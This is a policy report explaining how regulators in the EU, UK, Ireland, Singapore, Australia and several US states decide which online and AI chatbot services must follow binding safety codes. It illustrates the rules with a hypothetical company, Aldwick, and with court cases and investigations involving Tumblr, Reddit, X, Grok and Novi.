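# How regulators decide which AI services must follow binding safety codes

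## What does it mean to designate a service, and what follows from it?

In online safety and artificial intelligence (AI) law, designation is a formal decision that places a named service, or a class of services, under stricter duties and closer supervision than other services face. The European Union keeps a public list of the services it has designated. On 31 August 2026 it added OpenAI's ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot on the list, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). In some other countries, a service may owe strict duties without being on a list, because a statute covers it automatically, its own provider has judged it risky, or no minister has exempted it.

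### Why laws treat services differently

One reason not to write one set of rules for every website, app and chatbot is that harm tends to grow with reach. The EU's top tier for online platforms and search engines starts at 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population. The European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) explains that failures at that scale can affect people in several member states at once and may be unusually hard to identify and fix.

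Cost is another reason to exempt small firms. Bradford's *Does Size Matter?*, an economic analysis of small-business exemptions, points out that part of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, while the rule's benefit generally rises with the size of the firm. A yearly risk assessment costing €200,000 would take a fifth of the revenue of a firm that earns €1 million, but only 0.02% of the revenue of one that earns €1 billion. Goldman and Miers (2021), in *Regulating Internet Services by Size*, add that lighter rules for newcomers can help competition, since established firms already have compliance staff and cheaper capital. Keller, in *Only giant internet firms may be able to comply with one-size-fits-all rules*, warned the US Congress that if it designs laws only for the giants, no other firms will be able to comply. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, exempts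 micro and small enterprises from some of its duties "to avoid disproportionate burdens", according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

A narrower top tier also lets regulators spend their time where they expect the most harm. In less than a year of enforcing the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom opened investigations into more than 90 platforms and issued six fines, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report on regulating the most capable AI models, compares such a tier with American banking law, under which the Federal Reserve gives extra scrutiny to banks with at least $250 billion in assets.

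These reasons do not always apply to the same firms. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, has one of the largest audiences on the internet, yet Goldman and Miers counted only about 250 employees there in 2021. A rule based on audience size would group it with companies hundreds of times richer. Thresholds also change how firms behave. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* describes studies in which a disproportionate number of firms are just below the size at which they would lose regulatory relief.

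### From definition to duty

Laws of this kind first define which kinds of service they cover, such as search engines or sites where users share content. They then use a test to move some of those services into a stricter tier. Providers in that tier take on duties, such as assessing risks or checking users' ages, and the regulator gains powers, such as demanding data and imposing fines.

The online retailer Shein at first sold only its own goods in the EU, so it did not count as an online platform, however many customers it had. It became one in June 2023, when it began to let outside traders sell through its site. In February 2024 it reported 108 million average monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold for designation, and the European Commission designated it two months later. Designated providers must assess the systemic risks of their services, meaning the broad social harms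 that a very large service can cause. They must do so again before they launch any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

The order of the steps matters for AI because a chatbot with a hundred million users has no obligations under a law whose definition it does not fit. The European Commission wrote in 2025 that AI systems would come under the top tier if they counted as platforms or search engines and then reached the required number of users. The EU's AI Act, a separate law, relies far more on the test to decide which systems have obligations. Its definition of an AI system is broad, but 85% of systems were expected at the proposal stage to have no obligations under it, according to the European Commission's published answers on the Act.

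A firm can challenge its designation in court. The online retailer Zalando did so and lost in the EU's General Court in September 2025. The regulator can also withdraw a designation. By November 2025, the European Commission had made 25 decisions to designate and had withdrawn one designation.

### Model, system and service

Different laws apply to different layers of an AI product. An imaginary company, Aldwick, trains an AI model, runs a public chatbot on it and sells other firms access to the model.

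*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents and found no clear, consistent line between models and systems. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, plus the architecture that determines how a computer uses them. To let people chat with the model, Aldwick has to add a page where they type, standing instructions that shape the answers (a system prompt), filters that block some answers, and perhaps a tool that searches the web. The model and these additions together form an AI system. The service is that system as Aldwick offers it to the public, under a name and terms of use, with users who can be counted. Online safety laws mostly regulate services, while the AI Act has separate rules for systems and for general-purpose models, which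 can do many different tasks.

Aldwick sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets another firm's software send text to the model and get replies back. A toymaker might use it to build a talking bear. Under the AI Act, Aldwick is then the provider of the model and the toymaker is the provider of the system, and both can have duties, as the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*. Aldwick must, for instance, give the toymaker documentation on what the model can and cannot do, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

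Aldwick holds both roles for its own chatbot. It would still have the model provider's duties if it kept the model in-house, because the Commission gives building a model into a website chatbot as an example of placing that model on the market, according to the law firm Freshfields.

A criminal case in China depended on the same distinction. The developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app that ran on another company's model, argued that the model was inherently able to produce sexual content and that their app only gave users access to that ability. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted them of producing obscene materials for profit. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked at what the developers themselves controlled, including their changes to the system prompt and how they configured the safety constraints.

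Companies' own labels do not reliably distinguish the layers. OpenAI issued a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes product-level safety filtering. Sun and colleagues argue that bundling a model into a larger package should make no legal difference, and that the firm selling the package remains a model provider.

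### Four criteria

Legislators sort services and models by type of service, number of users, risk of harm and technical capability. For Aldwick, each criterion depends on a different fact.

| Criterion | The fact about Aldwick | Layer | When the fact is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of service | Whether the chatbot searches the web, lets users share content with each other, or only converses | Service | At launch, and again with each new feature |
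| Number of users | How many people in the country or region use the chatbot each month | Service | After launch |
| Risk of harm | Whether children use it, whether it can make sexual images, how well its filters work | System and service | As an estimate before launch, with evidence afterwards |
| Technical capability | How much computation went into training, and how the model scores on tests such as finding software flaws | Model | Computation before training, test scores after it |

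The last column affects which duties are possible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that a developer can hardly take special care with its training data if it learns only after release that it has crossed a threshold. The report also recommends asking who can check the figure. Outsiders can rerun a capability test, but they may need to monitor the developer's computers to verify training computation.

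Even a service's type, which looks like the easiest of these facts to establish, can be unclear when a product does several things. According to Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, the EU designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and the designation covers the part that retrieves information but not the part that talks. User numbers also depend on what counts as the service. Goldman and Miers ask whether a measure of Google's size should apply to the parent company, to Gmail or to a web domain. A child who talks to the toymaker's bear relies on Aldwick's model without opening Aldwick's chatbot, so a count of the chatbot's users would miss that child.

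Risk is the criterion that most closely matches the laws' purpose, but it is also the hardest to define. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) observes that no major framework has yet defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. Capability is easier to quantify. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, but that number is only a proxy for danger.

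Laws in other fields often use a firm's headcount to decide which firms they cover. The California report advises against such general measures for AI, because a small developer can produce a very influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and a large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

### Four ways into a tier

A statute can apply its criterion automatically, so that any firm that meets it owes the duties from that moment, without anyone having to make a decision. American labour law, for example, automatically exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping. Under such a statute, Aldwick's lawyers would have to notice for themselves that the company had met the criterion.

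Alternatively, a regulator or minister decides whether a service is covered, as the Commission did with Shein and ChatGPT. Everyone can then see which services are on the list. But the official has to act first and needs reliable information to do so, which is why the Digital Services Act makes platforms and search engines publish their user numbers every six months.

Another method relies on the provider's own risk assessment. Aldwick would examine its chatbot, judge how likely it is to cause particular harms and take measures in proportion. UK law relies heavily on such assessments, which Ofcom can check afterwards. Mondaq reports that Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X in January 2026. The investigation covers, among other things, whether X failed to assess the risk of illegal content before it introduced or changed its Grok chatbot. The weakness of this method is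 that a firm benefits from rating its own risks as low. *Bounding the Black Box* cites the legal scholar Ebers's criticism that providers under the AI Act largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. The California report cites an earlier AI policy in New York, which let firms decide whether it applied to them and met with widespread "null compliance".

Australia takes the opposite approach and includes services by default. The bill that its government published in September 2026 covers nine broad categories of online service, including a new one for services that let users generate material with AI and share it. The minister may exempt classes of service that pose little risk to Australians or have few Australian users (Mondaq, *Digital Duty Of Care*, 2026). Parliament passed the legislation in November (So, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*, 2026).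 Aldwick is therefore covered from the first day, whatever its size, unless the minister exempts its whole class.

A single law can combine these methods, for instance by setting an automatic threshold for most cases and letting a regulator decide on the ones it misses.

### Voluntary codes, binding codes and duties of care

The duties themselves come in different legal forms. Suppose teenagers are asking Aldwick's chatbot for advice on extreme dieting.

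Under a voluntary code, Aldwick promises to steer such conversations towards help. If it later drops the promise, it may lose goodwill, but the code doesn't let any regulator fine it. EU member states can encourage such codes for AI systems not classed as high-risk.

A binding code is a set of safety rules that a regulator makes or approves, with penalties for breach. It might require Aldwick to check users' ages and block certain answers to minors. Aldwick knows what it has to do, and the regulator only has to show that Aldwick didn't do it, even if no teenager was harmed. The drawback is that fixed rules become outdated. If the chatbot gains a voice or memory feature that the code doesn't cover, Aldwick can follow every rule and still run a dangerous product.

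A duty of care obliges Aldwick to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, but it has no such list and lets the company choose the steps. Biometric Update's *Australia shifts online safety debate from age checks to platform accountability* reports that Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, compared the duty to basic safety standards for cars, toys and food. A new feature falls under the duty as soon as it exists. But Aldwick may not learn whether its precautions were enough until a regulator or court examines them, perhaps after someone has been hurt.

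Since 2021, industry in Australia has developed codes that a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, enforces. The bill would retire the codes for unlawful and harmful material after a 12-month transition and instead require providers to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". Corporations that fail to do so would face civil penalties of up to A$109.2 million.

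## Which chatbots escape laws written for platforms and search engines?

Legislators wrote most online safety laws for search engines and for social networks, where people see what others post, and a chatbot may be neither. The EU classed ChatGPT as a search engine. The UK's Online Safety Act imposes no duties on the providers of some chatbots. Several American states have instead passed laws specifically for chatbots, whose drafters had to decide which chatbots to cover.

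Many chatbot users are children. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two thirds of adults also use chatbots, and that both children and adults turn to them for companionship.

### The UK's three-part test

The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT was released. It covers three kinds of service. A user-to-user service lets people come across what other users have generated, uploaded or shared there. A search service lets people search more than one website or database. The third kind publishes pornographic images, video or audio.

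According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot is outside the Online Safety Act if it meets all three of these conditions: people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Adding a single feature can therefore bring a chatbot under the Act.

The feature that brings a chatbot under the Act also determines its duties. User-to-user and search services fall under Part 3, which requires providers to assess and reduce the risks from illegal content and from content harmful to children. A service covered only because it can produce pornography falls under Part 5, where the main duty is to keep children out with effective age checks.

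Even a chatbot covered by the Act can produce content that the Act does not regulate. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Part 3 duties apply to AI-generated content only if users share it with each other or encounter it in or via search results. Part 3 therefore does not cover content that a chatbot generates for one person without searching.

Suppose that Aldwick, the imaginary company with its own model and chatbot, launches a companion app in which each user talks to an invented friend. The app doesn't search the web, users can't contact each other, and its filters reliably block pornography. It therefore meets all three of Ofcom's conditions for falling outside the Act, and Aldwick has no duties for Ofcom to enforce, even if the app gives a 14-year-old a starvation diet. Even with ten million users, the app would stay outside the Act, because the Act's size categories apply only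 to services it already covers. If relaxed filters let the app make pornographic images, Aldwick would have to check users' ages, but it would still have no duty about the diet.

Aldwick then adds web search, which makes the app a search service. The children's safety duties may apply if the chatbot passes on the diet from a website, but not if it composes the same diet from what the model learned in training. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, doubts whether the duties cover even the diet from the website. The Act defines search results as content presented "in response to a search request made by the user", and here the chatbot decides what to search for.

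Next, Aldwick lets users design their own characters and publish them for others to talk to. Ofcom told companies in an open letter in November 2024 that an app of this kind is a user-to-user service, and that anything the user-made bots produce counts as user-generated content. Rei-Anderson questions whether the bots' output counts, since user-generated content must be something another user may encounter through the service. Other users can see a character's name and picture, but what it writes in a private chat may reach only one person. If Rei-Anderson is right, the Act would cover the app but not most of its conversations.

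Finally, a social network builds Aldwick's chatbot into its site. The network was already a user-to-user service, so when a user posts an image the chatbot made, the network has the same duties as it would for a photograph the user had taken. Those duties fall on the network because it runs the service, even though Aldwick built the model.

Ministers have described the gap as small. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) says that the Act already covers most of the chatbots that children use most, and that these must act on harmful content such as instructions for eating disorders. Counting the chatbots covered overstates how much protection children have, because on Ofcom's reading the Act can cover a chatbot without covering the instructions it writes in a private conversation.

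### Grok and Novi

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to create sexual images of real women and children and spread them on the social network X. Grok was available both as an account on X and as a separate app.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. Because X is a user-to-user service, Ofcom could examine X's risk assessment and whether X had tried to prevent the images from spreading and had removed them quickly. But in its February statement, Ofcom said that the Act did not let it investigate the creation of illegal images on the separate app. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks, because the app could produce pornography.

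On 6 February, it became a crime in the UK to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. A person who used the separate app to do either could be committing an offence, but the app's provider had no duty under Part 3 to prevent it.

The X case has since narrowed. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated in October, reports that some age-restricted pornography on X had remained visible to accounts that had not proved their age. X changed its system when Ofcom raised the problem. Ofcom then set aside the child-protection part of the case, without reaching a finding, to concentrate on X's duties about illegal content. The investigation was still open, and X could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

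Three days after opening the X case, Ofcom began to investigate Novi, a company that runs an AI companion site, joi.com. Ofcom estimated that in late 2025 the site had a monthly audience of nearly 6.5 million people worldwide, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) examines whether Novi failed to use effective age checks to keep children away from pornography, and whether it failed to carry out and record an assessment of whether children were likely to use the site. Both duties belong to Part 3, so Ofcom is treating the site as more than a publisher of pornography. Ofcom had announced no outcome by June 2026.

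Ofcom used the Act's pornography provisions against Undress.cc, a "nudification" site that makes clothed people in photographs appear naked. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* cites section 81, the age-check duty in Part 5. That duty protects children who might visit the site but not the people in the photographs.

### A power to add "AI services"

In February 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to close the loophole. *AI chatbots to face strict online safety rules in UK* (Ziady, 2026) reported that an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill would make chatbot providers comply with the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. Parliament instead gave ministers the power to impose such duties later.

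The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April. It lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act 2023 by regulations, to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or assist serious offences that the 2023 Act lists as priorities. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate content with AI, or has a part that can, however little of its content comes from AI. This definition would cover Aldwick's companion app, which fell outside the existing law. It would also include an online photo editor or a word processor with a button that rewrites a paragraph.

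The regulations can narrow the scope again. They can treat kinds of service differently, exempt some from particular duties, and set up a register with threshold conditions like the one the 2023 Act created for large platforms. They can also extend Ofcom's powers to demand information and impose fines, and apply to services run from abroad. They cannot change the Act's definition of "harm".

In March, the House of Lords had instead approved amendments from Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, that would have made it a crime to supply a chatbot that produced certain content, or one that nobody had properly assessed for risk. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) explains that, for adult users, the offence would have covered content promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security. For users under 18, it would also have covered pornography and encouragement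 of suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. Offenders could have gone to prison for up to five years.

The two plans differed in the products they covered as well as in their penalties. Kidron's text, as quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), referred to products that respond to commands "in a way that mimics a human" or hold conversations that mimic human ones. Supporters of the government's version objected that this wording would miss image generators and online chatbot toys such as Gabbo, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Chi Onwurah contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The government's definition covers both because they generate content.

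In an April speech recorded by Parallel Parliament, a peer called the government's power sweeping and open-ended, and complained that a promise to report on progress would protect nobody in the meantime. The peer also pointed out that the power covers only illegal content, so it leaves out designs that imitate a relationship and make children emotionally dependent. The Lords then voted 121 to 115 against insisting on the offence, as UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records, and it did not become law.

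That objection about legal but harmful material is hard to answer with the Crime and Policing Act alone. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* gives the example of a chatbot whose replies encourage self-harm without being illegal. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, passed on the same day, may partly address this gap by letting ministers require a service to keep out children below a certain age or to switch off particular features for them.

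*Growing up in the online world* set out how the government meant to use that second power. Under-18s would lose access to chatbots that primarily offer sexualised content, and other chatbots could not offer children sexual role-play. Chatbots would also have to impose regular breaks on under-18s, although the government had not decided how long or frequent these would be. The government promised to exempt chatbots typically used in business or customer service, and left the definitions to regulations it intends to introduce by July 2027.

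The power over illegal content has an earlier deadline. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they have already presented draft regulations. No draft appears to have reached Parliament by early December. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), a statement by the minister for online safety on 16 November, still described the Act as placing duties on user-to-user and search services. Aldwick's original companion app remains outside the Act for now.

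Bringing such apps under the law may be easier than writing duties that suit them. Under the 2023 Act, platforms must consider how quickly and widely content can spread through their service, which has little relevance when a chatbot writes to one person. Rei-Anderson also warns that a duty to find illegal content could lead companies to monitor private conversations. A site such as Hugging Face, where developers download models, might have to test each model it hosts.

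Parliament has acted directly against some tools. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) describes new offences of making or supplying tools for generating child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images of real people. These offences apply to companies as well as individuals, and they depend on what the tool is for, regardless of whether it counts as a search or user-to-user service.

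### American laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Washington, Oregon and Idaho passed laws on conversational or companion chatbots in 2026. Each law applies automatically to any chatbot that fits its description. Neither New York nor California sets a minimum number of users.

In California, operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so a company that misjudges whether its product fits the definition may learn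 of its mistake through a lawsuit.

The definitions use three different tests. New York's depends on design and covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Oregon's is similar. Idaho's depends on main function and covers services that primarily simulate human conversation. California's depends on capability and treats a chatbot as a companion if it gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which includes sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Washington's definition also depends on capability.

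These tests can give different results for the same product. Suppose Aldwick sells its general chatbot as an office assistant, but it remembers its users, and some lonely ones talk to it every night about their lives.

Aldwick has a good chance of escaping New York's law, which excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. It can point to its advertising and design documents, and it could also argue that the assistant never asks how users are feeling unless they bring it up. An investigator who suspected that Aldwick wanted people to become attached to the assistant might need the company's internal records to prove it.

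Under a main-function test, the assistant probably counts because it mostly holds conversations, whatever the subject. The same test can miss a companion character inside a large shopping app, where chat is a minor feature. Similarly, the ban in the UK government's plan for sexualised chatbots covers services that primarily offer sexual content. It would not reach a general chatbot with a sexual role-play mode, so the government added a separate rule about features.

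California's test is the easiest for an outsider to apply because it depends on what Aldwick's assistant can do, much more than on the company's intentions or advertising. A researcher or parent can talk to the assistant for a week and see whether it remembers them and behaves like a friend. But most general chatbots can now do both, so the test covers far more than the apps people usually call companions. The UK's definition of an AI service is even broader, since it requires only the ability to generate content.

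### Tutors and customer-service bots

Critics of broad definitions usually complain that they catch harmless products. For example, a Spanish-tutoring chatbot that plays a café owner, remembers a pupil's mistakes and asks about her weekend is human-like and sustains a relationship. Its maker might have to add warnings and keep records because of a risk that lawmakers associated with AI girlfriends. The maker might instead remove the memory and personality, which help the pupil learn. The UK government accepts in *Growing up in the online world* that a chatbot with a human persona can help children practise a foreign language in some supervised settings.

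Legislators have mostly exempted particular uses. California excludes bots used only for customer service, for a business's own operations, or for certain kinds of productivity, research and technical help. It also excludes video game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex. A voice-controlled speaker is exempt if it neither sustains a relationship nor produces replies likely to stir the user's emotions, so a talking toy bear that befriends a child would not qualify.

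The wording of such exemptions matters because a retailer's help bot may run on a general model that will also discuss a customer's divorce. California exempts bots used "only" for customer service, so the retailer has a reason to keep the bot to questions about orders and refunds. The UK's proposed exemption, which like California's does not mention tutors, covers chatbots "typically used" in business or customer service, so it could protect the retailer even if some teenagers confided in the bot every evening.

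Defenders of a broad definition can also reply that a child may tell a tutor about self-harm just as readily as she would tell a companion, and that providing a reminder and a plan for such moments would be a small burden for the tutor's maker. This argument is convincing for duties as light as California's, but it would have been much weaker for the House of Lords' offence, under which a supplier who misjudged its product could have faced prison.

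## How does a regulator name the services bound by a code?

The American chatbot laws leave each company to judge whether they cover its product. In Ireland and Singapore, a regulator can decide this in advance by naming services, and can then apply a binding code to them.

### Ireland's route from definition to code

The Online Safety and Media Regulation Act 2022 provided for Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, and let it designate online services and write safety codes for them. It can designate only a "relevant online service". The Law Reform Commission's consolidated text of the statute, *Online Safety and Media Regulation Act 2022* (2022), defines this as a video-sharing platform or another internet service that makes user-generated content available. The provider must also be under Irish jurisdiction.

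For most of these services, designation is optional. The regulator must consider the service's nature and scale, how much harmful content is on it, how likely users are to come across that content, and the risk of harm, especially to children. It must also consider the rights of the provider and the users. It can designate one service by name or a whole category.

The regulator must designate video-sharing platforms, both as a category and by name, so it only has to decide whether a service fits the definition. Offering videos to the public must be the service's main purpose, the main purpose of a separable section, or "an essential functionality". The provider must also organise the videos, for instance with a recommendation algorithm, without controlling which ones people upload.

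Designating Tumblr, a blogging platform, took four and a half months from the regulator's first letter. On 14 August 2023 the regulator published its designation of the category and wrote to Tumblr about the figures it might request. *Tumblr Incorporated v Commisiun na Mean* (Phelan, 2024), the High Court judgment on Tumblr's later challenge, recounts what followed. In September the regulator sent a formal information notice, which it is an offence to ignore without a reasonable excuse. Tumblr replied in October. In November the regulator sent a draft designation with eight pages of reasons, and Tumblr objected to it on 8 December. The final designation took effect on 29 December.

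That month the regulator named ten services: Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, LinkedIn, X, Pinterest, Tumblr, Reddit and Udemy, which sells online courses. The regulator could charge them a levy, but it had no code to apply to them yet. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Designations & Online Safety Code application*, the regulator made the Online Safety Code on 10 October 2024 and decided a week later to apply it. Under the Act, applying a code is a separate decision with its own consultation. Providers had until 19 November 2024 to implement Part A of the Code and until 21 July 2025 to implement Part B. A breach can cost a provider €20 million or 10% of its relevant turnover, whichever is greater.

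The regulator applied the Code to the whole category of video-sharing platforms under Irish jurisdiction, as well as to the services it named. The Code therefore binds even a platform missing from the list. Naming a platform removes the doubt about whether it belongs to the category.

### Reddit and Tumblr challenge their designations

Tumblr argued in court that video was too small a part of its service. Videos made up 3.4% of what people posted on Tumblr in the EU, and the average active user there watched them for about 32 seconds a day. The Irish Examiner's *Tumblr seeks to be omitted from media regulator's video-sharing safety code* reports that Tumblr also said designation would have very serious consequences for a company with fewer than 200 employees and 40 moderators.

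The Irish definition comes from an EU directive on audiovisual media, which leaves out social networks where video is only an ancillary or minor feature. Under the European Commission's guidelines on that directive, regulators should consider how much video a platform carries, how prominently it presents videos, whether it makes money from them, and what tools it offers to attract viewers. A small number of videos can be enough for a service to be covered if they contribute significantly to its appeal or market success.

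The High Court upheld the designation on 20 June 2024 despite Tumblr's low share of video, as DLA Piper's *Irish High Court decisions bring clarity with victory for Coimisiún na Meán* explains. Munch (2024), in *Irish High Court confirms designation of Reddit and Tumblr as VSPs*, adds that the platform's size was irrelevant. This is consistent with the Act, which requires the regulator to consider scale when designation is optional but to designate video-sharing platforms regardless. The regulator must still consider size when deciding what to demand of a platform, because the directive requires measures to be proportionate to size.

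Reddit, a discussion forum site, made two other arguments, which Phelan (2024) summarises in *Reddit Incorporated v Commisiun na Mean*. Reddit said that Ireland had no jurisdiction over it because it was an American company, and that the regulator should have counted only videos hosted on Reddit itself, not those that users embedded or linked to from other sites.

Phelan dismissed this challenge on the same day. Under the Act, a video platform with no base in the EU still falls under Irish jurisdiction if another company in its group is established in Ireland. She reasoned that embedded videos allow "video sharing activity of the type which it is sought to control", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. People can watch them without leaving Reddit, which makes money from them and helps to organise them through its recommender system. The European Audiovisual Observatory says the judge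 did not need to decide whether links alone would have been enough, because Reddit also hosted videos directly. Irish Legal News' *High Court* reports that she found the regulator had taken "great care" over its decision.

Reddit obtained leave to appeal in October 2024, according to Pinsent Masons (2024). But in May 2025 the regulator removed Reddit from the list because a Dutch company now provided the service to users in the EU, so it was no longer under Irish jurisdiction. Munch notes that the removal did not mean the original designation had been wrong.

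### X challenges the Code

X accepted that it was on the list but challenged the rules. In December 2024 it asked the High Court to review parts of the Code, including those that make platforms prohibit certain content and provide for suspensions. According to Digital Policy Alert's *X Internet Unlimited Company filed judicial review against Media Commission*, X argued that these provisions went further than the audiovisual directive required and intruded on matters that the Digital Services Act had already settled for the whole EU.

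A ruling that the provisions were invalid would probably have helped every platform bound by them, not just X. Bradley (2025), the judge in *X Internet Unlimited Company v Coimisiún Na Meán*, rejected the challenge on 29 July 2025, eight days after the deadline for Part B. According to Casemine's *Complementary not Conflict*, the ruling treated the two EU laws as complementary, so a platform can owe duties under both. X sought to appeal, and the case was back before the same judge in January 2026.

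The Code stayed in force, and on 8 September 2026 the regulator opened its first formal investigation under it, also into X. The regulator was concerned that X's age checks might not be effective (Molloy, 2026, *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code*).

### Could Ireland name a chatbot?

Suppose Aldwick bases its companion app in Ireland, and each user still talks only to an invented friend. To designate the app, the regulator would have to show that the app makes user-generated content available, meaning content created by a user and uploaded by the same or another user. The friend's messages are hard to fit into that definition because software composes them and nobody uploads them.

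The messages and photographs that users send to the friend fit better. They are private, but that may not matter, since the Act allows codes to apply to private messaging and private storage services, at least for content linked to specified criminal offences. The regulator could therefore try to designate the app because of what users upload. This would do little to protect a teenager if the friend gave them a starvation diet. The Act's category for eating disorders covers content "by which a person promotes or encourages" such behaviour, so the regulator would have to argue that Aldwick was the person encouraging it.

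Adding web search would strengthen the case for designation. The Act includes services that make user-generated content available by providing access to another service, and a chatbot that retrieves forum posts arguably does so. The regulator would still have to weigh the app's scale and risks, consult Aldwick and probably write a new code, because it designed the existing one for video-sharing platforms. A public feed where users post clips made with the app could require the regulator to designate Aldwick, if a court accepted that a person who types a prompt has created the resulting video.

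Coimisiún na Meán's *Register of designated online services*, last updated in September 2025, lists no chatbots. The regulator does help supervise ChatGPT, but under the Digital Services Act. According to Legit.ng's *EU Officially Designates ChatGPT, Two Others, Sets Date and Gives 9 Conditions*, it shares that work with the European Commission because ChatGPT is established in Ireland.

Irish proposals to cover more AI services have relied on AI law and left the designation power unchanged. In February 2026 the regulator's chair, Jeremy Godfrey, told a parliamentary committee that it might be useful to widen the EU AI Act's high-risk class to include more chatbots and generative tools. He also suggested considering a ban on deploying systems that can make intimate images of real people without their consent, as The Irish Times' *Changes to make online world safer have ‘not been sufficient’*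 (2026) reports.

Months after the controversy over Grok's sexual images, the Irish government approved the drafting of amendments that would let Coimisiún na Meán act against AI systems that generate such images or child sexual abuse material. The Journal's *Media regulator to monitor breaches by AI that generates nude images* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The regulator could act on what a system generates, without first having to show that users had uploaded anything. The powers would not cover an AI system that generates a starvation diet.

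### Singapore's test of reach or impact

Singapore's regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gained the power to designate services in February 2023, when a new part of the Broadcasting Act took effect. IMDA can designate services with "significant reach or impact" in Singapore, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Online Safety Code issued by IMDA takes effect to enhance online safety*. Either is enough, so a service with a small audience could qualify if its effects were serious.

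A service must first belong to a type listed in a schedule to the Act. The government began with only social media services (Mothership, 2022). In a government survey that year, about three in five users said they had come across harmful content on social media, a higher share than for search engines, news sites or online shops. The companies behind the most popular services were also based abroad, where the existing Broadcasting Act did not apply.

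IMDA's *Designated Social Media Services* (2023) names six services: Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube and HardwareZone, a local discussion site. IMDA's *Code of Practice for Online Safety* (2023) has bound them since 18 July 2023 and specifies outcomes they must achieve, particularly for children. A draft of the code required them to minimise users' exposure to harmful content and give users tools to manage their own safety, according to Mondaq's *Bill to enhance online safety passed in Parliament*. IMDA can also order social media services to block access to egregious content. It publishes assessments of the six, such as its *Online Safety Assessment Report 2025*, which covers the year to March 2025.

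A second code covers major app stores, including those of Apple, Google, Samsung, Microsoft and Huawei. From 1 April 2026 they had to stop children from downloading apps unsuitable for their age. The Straits Times' *Govt studying need for safeguards to curb harms of online games* notes that the code does not cover Steam, a popular computer game store, which only asks users for their date of birth before they download a mature-rated game.

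The police use a similar method against online crime, under a separate law. In August 2026 they announced a code for the seven messaging and conferencing services they judged to pose the highest scam risk, and another for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. According to CNA's *WhatsApp, Telegram and other messaging services face new anti-scam rules in Singapore*, WhatsApp and Telegram accounted for about 23% of scam cases in 2025. The social media code on scams does not cover X, YouTube or HardwareZone, which IMDA had designated for harmful content.

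Aldwick's companion app could plausibly meet the test of reach or impact if many Singaporeans used it or if it harmed children. But IMDA could not designate it as a social media service, because its users don't interact with each other. The government would first have to add a suitable type of service to the schedule. Until then, the app store code gives some indirect protection. A store may have to stop a 14-year-old from downloading the app, although she could still use it on Aldwick's website.

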